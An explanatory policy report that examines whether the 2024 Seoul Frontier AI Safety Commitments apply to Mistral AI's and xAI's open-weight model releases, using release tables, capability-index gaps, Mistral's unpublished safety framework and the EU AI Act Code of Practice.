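# Mistral AI and xAI: Open-Weight Releases and the Seoul Safety Commitments

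## What did Mistral and xAI promise in Seoul, and does the promise cover open weights?

Mistral AI and xAI build large language models, the AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Mistral as a leading French AI company known for open-weight models, which anyone can download. xAI, which much of the press in 2026 calls SpaceXAI, is Elon Musk's AI company and makes the Grok models. On 21 May 2024 both companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments), a voluntary pledge that the British and South Korean governments announced as the AI Seoul Summit opened. Each signatory promised to publish a policy on severe risks, and to hold back any model whose risks it could not keep within limits it set itself. Both companies publish some of their models for download, and the pledge contains no rule about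 doing so. Whether it covers those releases depends on how one reads the words "deploy" and "frontier".

### What a company gives up when it publishes weights

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it answers a question. A developer can keep them on its own servers and sell access, or publish them as a file. With the file, anyone can run the model on their own machines and change it. The training data and code often stay private, which is why *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review guided by more than 100 experts, prefers "open-weight" to "open source" for most such models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

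Developers can guard against misuse by training a model to decline harmful requests. The company that hosts the model can also filter its inputs and outputs and ban customers who keep asking for help with a crime. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists seven things a host can do: monitor usage, cap the number of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off access, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse, and switch the model off. None of these measures works on a downloaded copy.

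Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is the only mitigation that still applies after release. They write for Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. Safety training is a weak mitigation because anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can weaken or remove its refusals. This can happen by accident when a user adapts the model for a harmless purpose.

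The company also cannot take the model back. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete a file, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual wrongdoers, but saved copies remain. If the company later finds a flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make people switch to it.

How much this matters depends on the model. Running and retraining the largest models takes expensive hardware and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk from them. But they add that one capable team can strip the safeguards and republish the model, after which less skilled people need only download it. Open weights also have large benefits. Outside researchers can audit the model, hospitals and law firms can run it without sending their data to anyone, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model they could never have afforded to train.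 Bengio and colleagues allow that these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous. A pledge like Seoul's should therefore be judged by whether it makes a company check how dangerous a model is before publishing it.

### The eight paragraphs

AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which consists of a preamble, eight numbered paragraphs and a few definitions. The 16 original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined on 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20 (MLex, 2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*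 (2024) page records the change on the same day.

In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy frontier AI responsibly, and to demonstrate this by publishing a safety framework on severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government's press release for the signing, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each company would publish a framework unless it had already done so.

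In Paragraph I, the companies promise to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. An assessment should consider what the model can do, the context in which the company deploys it, and how well the mitigations hold up against foreseeable use and misuse. If outsiders can retrain a model, their retraining it seems clearly foreseeable.

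Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation. It must check whether a model has crossed them and how close it is to doing so, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate (France for Mistral, the United States for xAI), but the company makes the final choice. The commitments do not name any severe risks. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 nations and the European Union agreed on two candidates a day later, which were meaningful help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and an ability to evade human oversight.

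Under Paragraph III, the companies agreed to set out how they will find and apply mitigations that keep risk within the thresholds. The two examples given are changing how the system behaves and "robust security controls for unreleased model weights".

Under Paragraph IV, the promise that made the headlines, a company must set out in advance what it will do when a model reaches a risk threshold. It may continue developing and deploying the model only if it judges that the residual risk (what remains after mitigation) would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigation cannot bring the risk below the threshold.

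In paragraph V, the companies promise to keep investing in all of this and to add mitigations when the existing ones prove inadequate. The promise to add mitigations is hard to apply to open weights, because a company can't add them to a copy on somebody else's computer. Tse and colleagues similarly observe that many risk management protocols assume the developer still controls access after launch.

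The remaining paragraphs deal with accountability. Under VI, the companies promise to assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources. Under VII, they promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the other promises, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They should still share the more sensitive detail with trusted actors such as their governments. Under VIII, they promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their risks and compliance, so a company that involved no outsiders could satisfy VIII by saying so.

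No regulator enforces the Seoul commitments, and only the signatories' reputations back them. The EU Code of Practice of July 2025 is also voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with a law. The Seoul preamble also lets a company change its approach if it announces the change and gives its reasons. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework months after the Paris deadline.

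### What the text contains about weights

Weights come up twice in the commitments, both times in passages about theft. One is the example in paragraph III. The other is in the preamble's list of best practices, where the companies promise cybersecurity and insider-threat protection for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". The text doesn't cover when a company may publish weights, what tests it should run first, or whether its thresholds should be stricter for a model it cannot recall.

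The word "unreleased" shows that the drafters knew some weights get released. They may have deliberately left open-weight models alone, or they may only have been acknowledging that nobody needs to guard a file that is already public. The second reading seems more natural, and it doesn't settle what a company must do before it publishes weights.

The commitments use "deploy" throughout without defining it, though they do define "home governments" and "frontier AI". They apply only to frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A company that wanted to publish weights without regard to the pledge could therefore claim to be exempt by arguing either that publishing is not deploying or that its model is not frontier AI.

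### Is publishing weights "deployment"?

The case for a narrow reading starts from the field's distinction between deployment and release. The glossary by Bengio and colleagues defines deployment as putting an AI system into operational use, and model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study or modify. On those definitions, Mistral releases a model and the hospital that installs it deploys it. The Seoul text also supports this reading, since it mentions weights only in connection with their security.

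This argument is reasonable but has two weaknesses. The glossary defines deployment for a *system*, meaning a model plus the software around it, but the Seoul companies made their promise about any "model or system". The glossary also groups "deployment and release" as one stage of the AI life cycle.

Evidence from the summit points the other way. On the closing day, Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary and a co-host, summed up the companies' task as setting thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", according to the UK government. She may have been speaking loosely, and her remark doesn't change the pledge's wording, but it is the nearest thing to a statement of intent from one of the governments that brokered it.

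In the press release for the signing, Meta's Nick Clegg promoted Llama 3 as an open-source model, and Najwa Aaraj of the Technology Innovation Institute said the institute was committed to open-sourcing its language models. If publishing weights were not deployment, Meta and the institute would have promised almost nothing about their main products. Dan Hendrycks, then xAI's safety adviser, referred there to "basic safety standards" and mentioned no exception for published models. The release includes no quote from Mistral.

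Later usage also supports the broad sense of "deploy". California's SB 53, a 2025 state law on frontier AI, defines the word as making a model available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", according to the text on CounselStack, a legal database. A download permits both modification and copying. The definition matters in practice because a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a model, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The law came after the 2024 pledge and cannot settle its meaning, but it does show that the broad sense is an ordinary one. Tse and colleagues, who include staff of a Seoul signatory, likewise treat weight release as one of a company's deployment options, and they would suspend the release of any model that crosses a red line.

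The broad reading is better because the narrow one would let a company conclude that a model was too dangerous to run on its own servers, behind its own filters, and then release the same model to the public without filters. Nobody drafting paragraph IV can have wanted that, but the text should have made the broad reading explicit.

On the broad reading, the pledge applies to the core of Mistral's business. Mistral must assess the risks of each frontier model before publishing it, and paragraph IV obliges it to withhold the weights if the risk would stay above its threshold. On the narrow reading, the commitments would cover only the models Mistral hosts for its customers.

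xAI's position is different, because it runs Grok as a service and has published the weights of older versions later. Suppose a company assessed a model properly when the service launched. Does it owe a second assessment when it publishes the weights a year on? Paragraph I does not mention a second one in so many words. But an assessment has to consider the context of deployment and the efficacy of the mitigations, and publication changes both: the filters and the account bans are gone. Tse and colleagues recommend fresh tests whenever the mode of release changes, for much this reason. An assessment of the hosted Grok would not, then, answer for the downloadable one.

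*AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) reports that the frameworks companies had published by late 2024 contained no proper procedure for deciding who should get which kind of access, from a chat window to a full download of the weights. Even on the broad reading, the Seoul text does not require signatories to write one. A signatory can comply by using a single set of thresholds for all its models, provided that it applies them honestly to what people can do once they have the weights.

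### Frontier at what date?

The other way out of the promise depends on the definition of frontier AI. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper*, written for the first summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, defined frontier AI in nearly the same words but compared models with "today's most advanced models". The Seoul version drops "today's", so it fixes no date for the comparison. No public explanation accompanies the change, which may have been only a tidying of the text.

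One reason to judge a model on the day its weights come out is that "frontier" ordinarily means the current edge. Bengio and colleagues still use "today's" in their 2026 definition. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open-weight models that approach or match the current frontier, and recommend lighter measures for those well below it. They reason from marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. An old model adds little if better ones are cheaply available everywhere. On this reading, a company could publish a retired model and owe nothing under the commitments.

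The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" in paragraph I counts against this. If the duty to manage a model's risks starts in training and continues through the model's life, it would be odd for it to lapse because a competitor has launched something better. The thresholds in paragraph II are also levels of risk, with no mention of how a model ranks against others. A model that could help someone make a weapon last year can still do so this year, and if its weights are published, it can do so without supervision. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even when each looks acceptable alone.

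It is also unclear how close a model has to come to the most advanced models to be covered. Taken literally, "match or exceed" would cover the products of two or three companies at any moment, and open-weight models hardly ever. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones in early 2026. The UK government, which co-wrote the pledge, had expected such a gap. Its 2023 paper *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, which carries a notice that it is not policy, predicted that open-source models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier". That prediction could support a strict reading. But under a strict reading, several of the 16 companies signed a pledge that applied to nothing they made, and the governments still announced it as a milestone. "Match" therefore has to allow some gap, but the text does not say how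 much, and it names no benchmark or amount of computing power that would settle a disputed case.

The two companies need different parts of this argument. The choice of date makes little difference to Mistral, because it published the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, while the model was still new. If Mistral wanted to argue that the promise doesn't cover Large 4, it would have to say that the model's capabilities were never close enough to those of the best models. Test results can support or undermine that claim.

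Whether the Seoul commitments covered xAI's release of Grok 2.5 depends almost entirely on the date at which the model is judged. xAI published the weights in August 2025, when it already had newer models. If Grok 2.5 is judged on that date, it was probably outside the commitments' definition, in which case xAI owed nothing under them for publishing it. If it is judged by its standing when xAI first put it into service, it is much more likely to fall inside the definition, and then the duty to assess it before release applies in full. The wording slightly favours the first view, since "the most advanced models" most naturally means the most advanced when the question is asked. The purpose of the commitments favours the second, and more strongly for weights than for a hosted service, because a company can retire a hosted model but cannot withdraw published weights.

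## Which weights has each company released, and which has it kept back?

Mistral has released weights steadily since September 2023, while xAI has released them for two models, Grok-1 and Grok 2.5. Whether the Seoul commitments cover a release depends largely on how capable the model was at the time. One measure of this is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The ECI combines dozens of benchmarks into one score, and the top score rose from 122 in March 2023 to 161 in spring 2026. The scores are rough. Epoch revises them as new results arrive and lists one Mistral model at 126 on one page and 128 on another, so a gap of a point or two means little.

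The two tables below list the main releases before and after 21 May 2024, with each model's gap in ECI points to the strongest closed model at the time. "Hosted only" means that the company sold access to the model but kept the weights. Most of the Mistral dates come from Mistral AI's *Changelog* (2026). Mistral AI's *Model weights*, which lists 32 downloadable models, including variants, is the source for the licences up to mid-2025.

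### Before the pledge

| Model | Date | Licence or access | Company's best model then? | Gap to best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27 Sep 2023 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | 19 points (103 to 122) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 Dec 2023 | Apache 2.0 | No | 9 points (113 to 122) |
| Mistral Large | 26 Feb 2024 | Hosted only | Yes | 5 points (120 to 125) |
| Grok-1 | 17 Mar 2024 | Apache 2.0 | Raw version only | – |
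| Mixtral 8x22B | 17 Apr 2024 | Apache 2.0 | No | – |

Mistral AI released its first model under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use. In *Mistral 7B* (2023), the company said the model could be used without restrictions.

On 8 December 2023 Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B by tweeting a link to an 87 GB torrent, a file that users pass directly between their own computers. It gave no explanation until three days later, as the programmer Willison (2023) noted in *Mixtral of experts*. Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B* page ranks the model fifth of the 33 tracked at the time. Mistral was already offering a stronger model, Mistral-medium, through an API (a connection that lets customers' software use a model on the company's servers), and claimed that it could compete with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In February 2024 Mistral also offered its new flagship, Mistral Large, through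 the API.

Grok-1 was a raw base model with 314 billion parameters, according to xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024). xAI finished the first stage of its training in October 2023 and published it without the later training that turns such a model into a chatbot. Developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests in that later stage, so the published Grok-1 would have had little or no refusal training. xAI signed the Seoul commitments two months after the release, so the release could not have breached them. The same is true of Mistral 7B and both Mixtrals, which were also released before the commitments existed.

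### After the pledge

On 22 May, the day after the signing, Mistral released a minor update to Mistral 7B under Apache 2.0, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 7B* (2024) page. The model is small and not frontier AI, and the more important releases came later.

| Model | Date | Licence or access | Company's best model then? | Gap to best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 29 May 2024 | Non-Production License | No, a coding model | – |
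| Mistral Large 2 | 24 Jul 2024 | Mistral Research License | Yes | 4 points (126 to 130) |
| Mistral Large 2.1 | 18 Nov 2024 | Mistral Research License | Yes | 8 points (129 to 137) |
| Mistral Small 3 | 30 Jan 2025 | Apache 2.0 | No | – |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | Hosted only | Yes | 14 points (133 to 147) |
| Grok 2.5 | Aug 2025 | Grok 2 Community License | No | 19 points (131 to 150) |
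| Mistral Large 3 | 2 Dec 2025 | Apache 2.0 | Yes | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 Apr 2026 | Modified MIT License | Probably | – |
| Mistral Large 4 | Preview 6 Oct 2026, weights later that month | Open weights | Yes | Lost 78% of blind coding comparisons with Claude Opus 5.5 |

Mistral Large 2 is the earlier release most relevant to the Seoul commitments. Mistral published its weights two months after signing, when the model was four points behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Jul 2024)* page ranks it fourth of the 68 models tracked at its release. If the phrase "match or exceed" in the definition of frontier AI allows any gap, it surely allows one this small. However, Mistral released Large 2 before the signatories' safety frameworks were due in February 2025.

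Mistral then fell in the rankings. Large 2.1 ranked 11th of 93 models at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* page, and Medium 3 ranked 25th of 115, according to its *Mistral Medium 3* page. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which would put Medium 3 a year behind OpenAI's o3. Comparing release dates gives a shorter lag of seven months, because Medium 3 tied with a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. Other developers' open models have tended to stay closer to the leading models. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the average gap between open and closed models on Epoch's index at 8 points, or about four months.

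Mistral called Large 3 its most capable model to date in *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), but compared it there with other open models. A day after the launch, the independent tester Vals AI (2025) reported that Large 3 "struggles across domains", including tasks where a model acts as an agent. It would be hard to argue that Large 3 is frontier AI.

The table's figure for Large 4 comes from a test that Mistral chose to publish in *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight*. Graders compared pairs of answers to coding prompts without knowing which model wrote which. They preferred Large 4 to three leading open models, but chose it over Claude Opus 5.5 only 22% of the time. Win rates on coding don't convert into ECI points, so this result can't be compared with the earlier gaps.

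Grok 2.5 was close to the frontier while it was xAI's best model, but well behind by the time xAI published its weights. Epoch AI's *Grok-2* page gives xAI's second-generation model 131 points, which was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. When the weights came out, GPT-5 had just been released with a score of 150, and xAI's own Grok 4 had 147. If scores rise 14 points a year, the gap to GPT-5 equals about 16 months. The lag is 11 months if measured from September 2024, by which time OpenAI's o1-mini had passed 131.

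### What Mistral sells and what it gives away

Mistral has changed its release policy more than once. In 2023 it released the weights of its smaller models for free and sold access to the better ones as a service. In July 2024 it released the weights of its flagship, Large 2, under a research licence. Firms that wanted to use the model commercially had to buy a separate licence.

During 2025, Mistral released the weights of its smaller models and kept back those of its larger ones. In June it launched its reasoning model, Magistral, in Small and Medium versions on the same day, and a month later it did the same with its coding model, Devstral. Users could download the Small versions under Apache 2.0, but neither Medium version is on Mistral's list of downloadable models. The list also omits Mistral Medium 3, the OCR models that read scanned documents, and the January 2025 version of Codestral,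 although Mistral had published the weights of the first Codestral.

Mistral has since released the weights of its top general models. Large 3 came out under Apache 2.0 in December 2025. The following April, Mistral published Medium 3.5, its first open-weight Medium model, under what its model card, *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B*, calls a Modified MIT License. Mistral now tells customers to replace Medium 3.5 with Large 4, according to its documentation page *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026). It began selling access to Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights after about three more weeks of training.

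The restrictions look commercial. A "non-production" or research licence stops a law-abiding firm from building a product on the model for free, but does little to stop someone who wants help with a weapon and would ignore the terms. For the purposes of the Seoul commitments, a model under the Mistral Research License is therefore as open as one under Apache 2.0, since the file is on the same site and works the same way. Keeping a model behind an API does reduce misuse, whatever Mistral's reason for doing so.

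### xAI and the Grok 3 promise

xAI opens old models. TechBriefly (2026) describes the pattern as publishing the previous generation once the newer one is stable, and gives Grok-1 as the first example. Grok-1 fits that description loosely at best, since xAI's announcement mentions no successor. Grok 2.5 fits it well. The repository page, xAI's *Grok 2*, describes the contents as a model "trained and used at xAI in 2024", and Grok 4 had come out the month before the weights did, as Alomar (2025) reported in *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk*.

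Musk announced the release of Grok 2.5 on X in August 2025. He called it "our best model last year" and added that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Six months later, in February 2026, a user asked him about making Grok 3 openly available, and he answered "Yes". His reply only repeated the August pledge, though TechBriefly wrote that it fulfilled the pledge.

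In the summer of 2026, It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) found Musk's record on such promises mixed. xAI published Grok-1 six days after he said in March 2024 that it would open Grok. But the window for releasing Grok 3 had closed "with nothing to show for it", and there was no sign of the model on Hugging Face. Nothing indicates that xAI has published it since, so as of early December 2026 the release appears to be about ten months overdue. Grok 2.5 is the only model whose weights xAI is known to have released since signing the Seoul commitments.

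The wait for Grok 3's weights is hard to blame on the lack of a newer model. Grok 4 launched in July 2025, before Musk promised the release, and by August 2026 the flagship was Grok 4.6, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). xAI may be waiting until it has two newer generations. It released Grok 2.5's weights only after Grok 4 launched, and by that pattern Grok 3's would follow Grok 5. That is a guess, and Musk promised a rough date without that condition.

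A late release does not violate the Seoul commitments, which do not require companies to publish weights. If xAI were holding back Grok 3 to test what people could do with a downloaded copy, it would be following paragraph I. Neither TechBriefly nor It's FOSS reports xAI giving that or any other reason for the delay.

In July 2026 xAI published Grok Build, a coding tool that runs on a user's own computer, under Apache 2.0. Despite the tool's name, xAI released only its program code, not the weights of a Grok model. The day before the release, users had discovered that the tool could upload the whole directory it was started in to xAI's cloud storage. One of them reported seeing it send passwords, photos and the keys to other machines, according to Willison in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. Musk promised to delete the data, and xAI disabled the feature. Publishing the code lets outsiders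 check what the tool does with users' files. In January 2026 xAI also opened the code that ranks posts in X's "For You" feed, but that was not a release of Grok's weights either.

### The reasons they give

xAI has offered little by way of argument. The Grok-1 announcement covers the model's size, architecture and licence and gives no reason for the release. Verdict connected it to Musk's complaints about OpenAI, which he said he had named "Open" AI because it was meant to be an open-source counterweight to Google, and which had become a "closed-source, maximum-profit company". That explains why Musk might want to be seen opening models. It does less to explain why he would open them a generation late, when they no longer compete with anyone's best product.

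Mistral has given several reasons for releasing weights, and they have changed as its customers have. In the September 2023 post that introduced the company, it said it would close the performance gap between "black-box and open solutions". It also called community-backed development the "surest path to fight censorship and bias", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Releases Generative AI Model Competitor to Meta's Llama 2*. In *Mixtral of experts* (December 2023), it wrote of letting the community benefit from original models so that new inventions would follow.

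By October 2026 the main argument for releasing weights was sovereignty. Mistral presents Large 4 as a model trained on European infrastructure that companies and public institutions can "own, customize, and control". This is partly a sales pitch, but the need is real. The American consultancy Booz Allen, which tested Large 4, praised it because clients with strict rules on where their data may go could run it themselves. An API can't fully meet that need, whereas the 2023 goal of spreading inventions could arguably still be met if releases were delayed some months for testing.

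On its 2025 list of downloadable models, Mistral wrote that they were "not tuned for safety" because it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes. That arrangement is sensible for a hospital or a bank, and Mistral pointed such users to a guide on adding safeguards. It does not work for a user who wants no moderation at all, and it leaves out safety tuning, the one safeguard that would have been part of the downloaded file. By the time it published Large 4, Mistral had changed its position and was advertising how often the model refuses malicious requests.

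## Did Mistral publish the safety framework it promised?

Mistral promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but 22 months after that deadline it apparently still has not done so. It has since signed the EU Code of Practice, which may have required it to write a very similar document, but it doesn't have to show most of that document to anyone except its regulator.

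### The record since February 2025

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, keeps a list of companies' safety frameworks called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In December 2025, it included frameworks from 12 of the 20 Seoul signatories. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six had published nothing: Mistral, Inflection AI, 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. Mistral had almost nine months to write a framework, so lack of time doesn't explain why it hadn't published one. Nvidia and Magic joined the pledge only days before the deadline, and both have frameworks.

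The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the next check in July 2026. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June, advises Mistral to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". The institute had also sent the nine companies a survey that asked about their frameworks. Five returned it, but Mistral did not, so it passed up a chance to point to any document the reviewers had missed.

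Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no Mistral framework either. They could have missed a file in the company's online trust centre, where it keeps security and compliance material. But Mistral promised to publish its framework, and one that interested outsiders can't find would barely fulfil that promise.

Mistral does publish other safety material. In June 2026 the *Ethical and Safe Use* section of its help centre held four articles, on advertising, children's use of its products, the privacy of conversations and how to report harmful content. The closest thing to a risk policy is Mistral's *Child abuse prevention* page, where the company commits to preventive principles for developing, deploying and maintaining its models. It promises to stress-test models throughout development for their ability to produce child abuse material, to feed the results back into training, and to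 reassess the models it already hosts. A safety framework works the same way, so Mistral evidently knows how to write one. But the page covers only one harm, and reassessing hosted models does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

The December 2025 *Mistral Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scores Mistral on what it disclosed about Mistral Medium 3. Mistral earned points for its terms of use, list of prohibited uses, tools for business customers and guidance on filtering. It earned none for risk thresholds, risk evaluations, outside testing before release or a body that reviews models before deployment. Those are roughly the subjects of Seoul paragraphs I, II, VI and VIII.

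The scoring was also lenient, since Mistral would have earned the point on thresholds just by disclosing that it used none. Medium 3 is only one model, and Mistral kept its weights private. But the reviewers accepted company-wide documents as evidence, so a general framework would have counted.

### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's AI Act bases developers' duties on how much computation went into training a model. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, developers of models trained with more than 10^23 operations must provide documentation and comply with copyright law. Above 10^25, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also make sure it is safe and secure. CSET puts GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and xAI's Grok 3 above the higher threshold. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models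 below that threshold to the systemic-risk category.

A rough calculation suggests that Mistral's Large 4 is above the threshold of 10^25 operations. *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Mistral trained it on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. At a third of that speed, the cluster would have done about 3.3 × 10^18 operations a second and passed 10^25 in about five weeks.

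A second estimate uses the model's size. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). Mistral says Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so the model would cross the threshold after about 34 trillion tokens. Other developers have reported similar amounts. Neither estimate is conclusive, because both depend on how long Mistral trained the model.

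The Act is vague about how a developer should assess systemic risk, and the Code fills in the detail. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. MLex's *AI Act’s code of practice as official compliance tool confirmed* (2025) names Mistral among the first signatories. The Commission's list of signatories marks only xAI as having signed a single chapter, so Mistral appears to have signed all three.

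The central document is the Safety and Security Framework, in which a company describes how it will identify, analyse and reduce systemic risks (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). The company sets measurable risk tiers and decides which are acceptable. It must always consider four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It may proceed with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

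METR (2025), which has drafted an example Framework, reads the Code as requiring a company to explain how it will meet each commitment, from risk identification to security. The company must also say who is responsible for what. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the system works.

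For each model above the threshold, the company also writes a Model Report, which gives the test results, the mitigations and the reasons for releasing the model. The table shows who sees these documents and two others. The row on model documentation follows the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

| Document | Who must receive it | What the public must get |
|---|---|---|
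| Safety and Security Framework | EU AI Office, unredacted, within five business days of adoption | A summary, but only where systemic risk makes one necessary |
| Model Report | EU AI Office, normally before the model goes on the market | A summary, on the same condition |
| Model documentation (licence, data, computation, energy) | EU AI Office and companies building on the model, on request | Nothing, though the Code encourages publication |
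| Summary of training data | No separate recipient | The whole summary, under the Act itself |

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act gives the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Mistral Large 2, have until August 2027 to comply. Large 3, Medium 3.5 and Large 4 came later and get no grace period. The Commission says it will focus its enforcement for companies that sign the Code on whether they adhere to it.

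Under the Code, a company must finish its Framework at least two weeks before it puts its first model with systemic risk on the market. The paid preview of Large 4 opened on 6 October 2026, so if the model is above the threshold for systemic risk, Mistral should have finished its Framework by late September. The AI Office may well have a copy.

### Why a Framework in Brussels does not keep the Seoul promise

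A good Framework under the Code would contain most of what Mistral promised in Seoul. The risk tiers serve as thresholds, and the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risk is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul text. The Code is also more specific about dangers, naming four where the Seoul text names none.

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their frameworks, so that anyone could hold a company to its own limits, but the Code requires a company to publish only a summary, and only "if and insofar as" one helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. That leaves the company plenty of room to decide that no summary is needed. It can also skip the summary if all its models are about as safe as, or safer than, a model already on the market that it knows well enough to compare. A company could therefore fully satisfy the AI Office without publishing any of its framework.

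Cohere, Amazon and Microsoft each published a framework even though they have commercial secrets too, which weakens any defense Mistral might base on the exception for sensitive details in Seoul paragraph VII.

The Code also can't explain why Mistral missed the Seoul deadline, because it appeared five months later, in July 2025. The Code and the Seoul commitments cover different models. The Code's safety chapter relies on a presumption based on training computation, while the Seoul commitments depend on capability. An efficient model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations could match the best in the world, and then only the Seoul commitments would clearly apply.

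Mistral could address the lack of a published framework with little effort. If it has written a Framework for the AI Office, it could remove the sensitive parts and post the rest. If it has decided not to publish one, under the Seoul preamble it is expected to announce that and give its reasons, which it does not appear to have done.

Mistral's record on training data suggests that a legal duty to publish makes a difference. Stanford's reviewers quoted a line from Mistral's help pages, "We do not communicate on our training datasets". Yet Mistral (2026) has published a training-data summary for Ministral 3 8B, a small model, on a standard form. In it, Mistral discloses that it trained the model on conversations with users who had not opted out and on text generated by its Small 3.1 and Medium 3 models. The Act requires Mistral to publish such a summary, but neither the Act nor the Code requires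 it to publish a full safety framework. California's SB 53 does require developers to publish one, but only large frontier developers.

### How the Code treats open weights

Under the AI Act, a developer that releases a free, open-source model does not have to keep the usual documentation unless the model poses systemic risk. Above the 10^25 FLOP threshold, developers of open-weight models have the same safety duties as developers of closed ones.

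Unlike the Seoul text, the Code also deals directly with model release. Samwald and colleagues ask companies to choose mitigations that suit the way they will release a model and that hold up when someone tries to break them, including by retraining the model. Refusals that a user can train away in an afternoon probably would not meet that standard. They list staged access as a possible mitigation, which can mean keeping the weights private at first. Mistral did something like this when it sold access to Large 4 before publishing the weights, but that does not show whether it used the interval to look for misuse.

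The Code requires companies to protect their models against theft and unauthorised release until they publish or securely delete the weights. This duty does not apply to models less capable than one people can already download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing a model worse than a free one. These exemptions mean that the security rules apply only loosely to a company like Mistral, which publishes its flagship model. The important decision for Mistral is whether to publish, and there the Code relies on the company's own judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

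Mistral made more promises in November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting on AI safety at the Élysée Palace. According to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the Seoul commitments helped lay the groundwork. Mistral signed alongside OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but xAI did not, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which has the full text.

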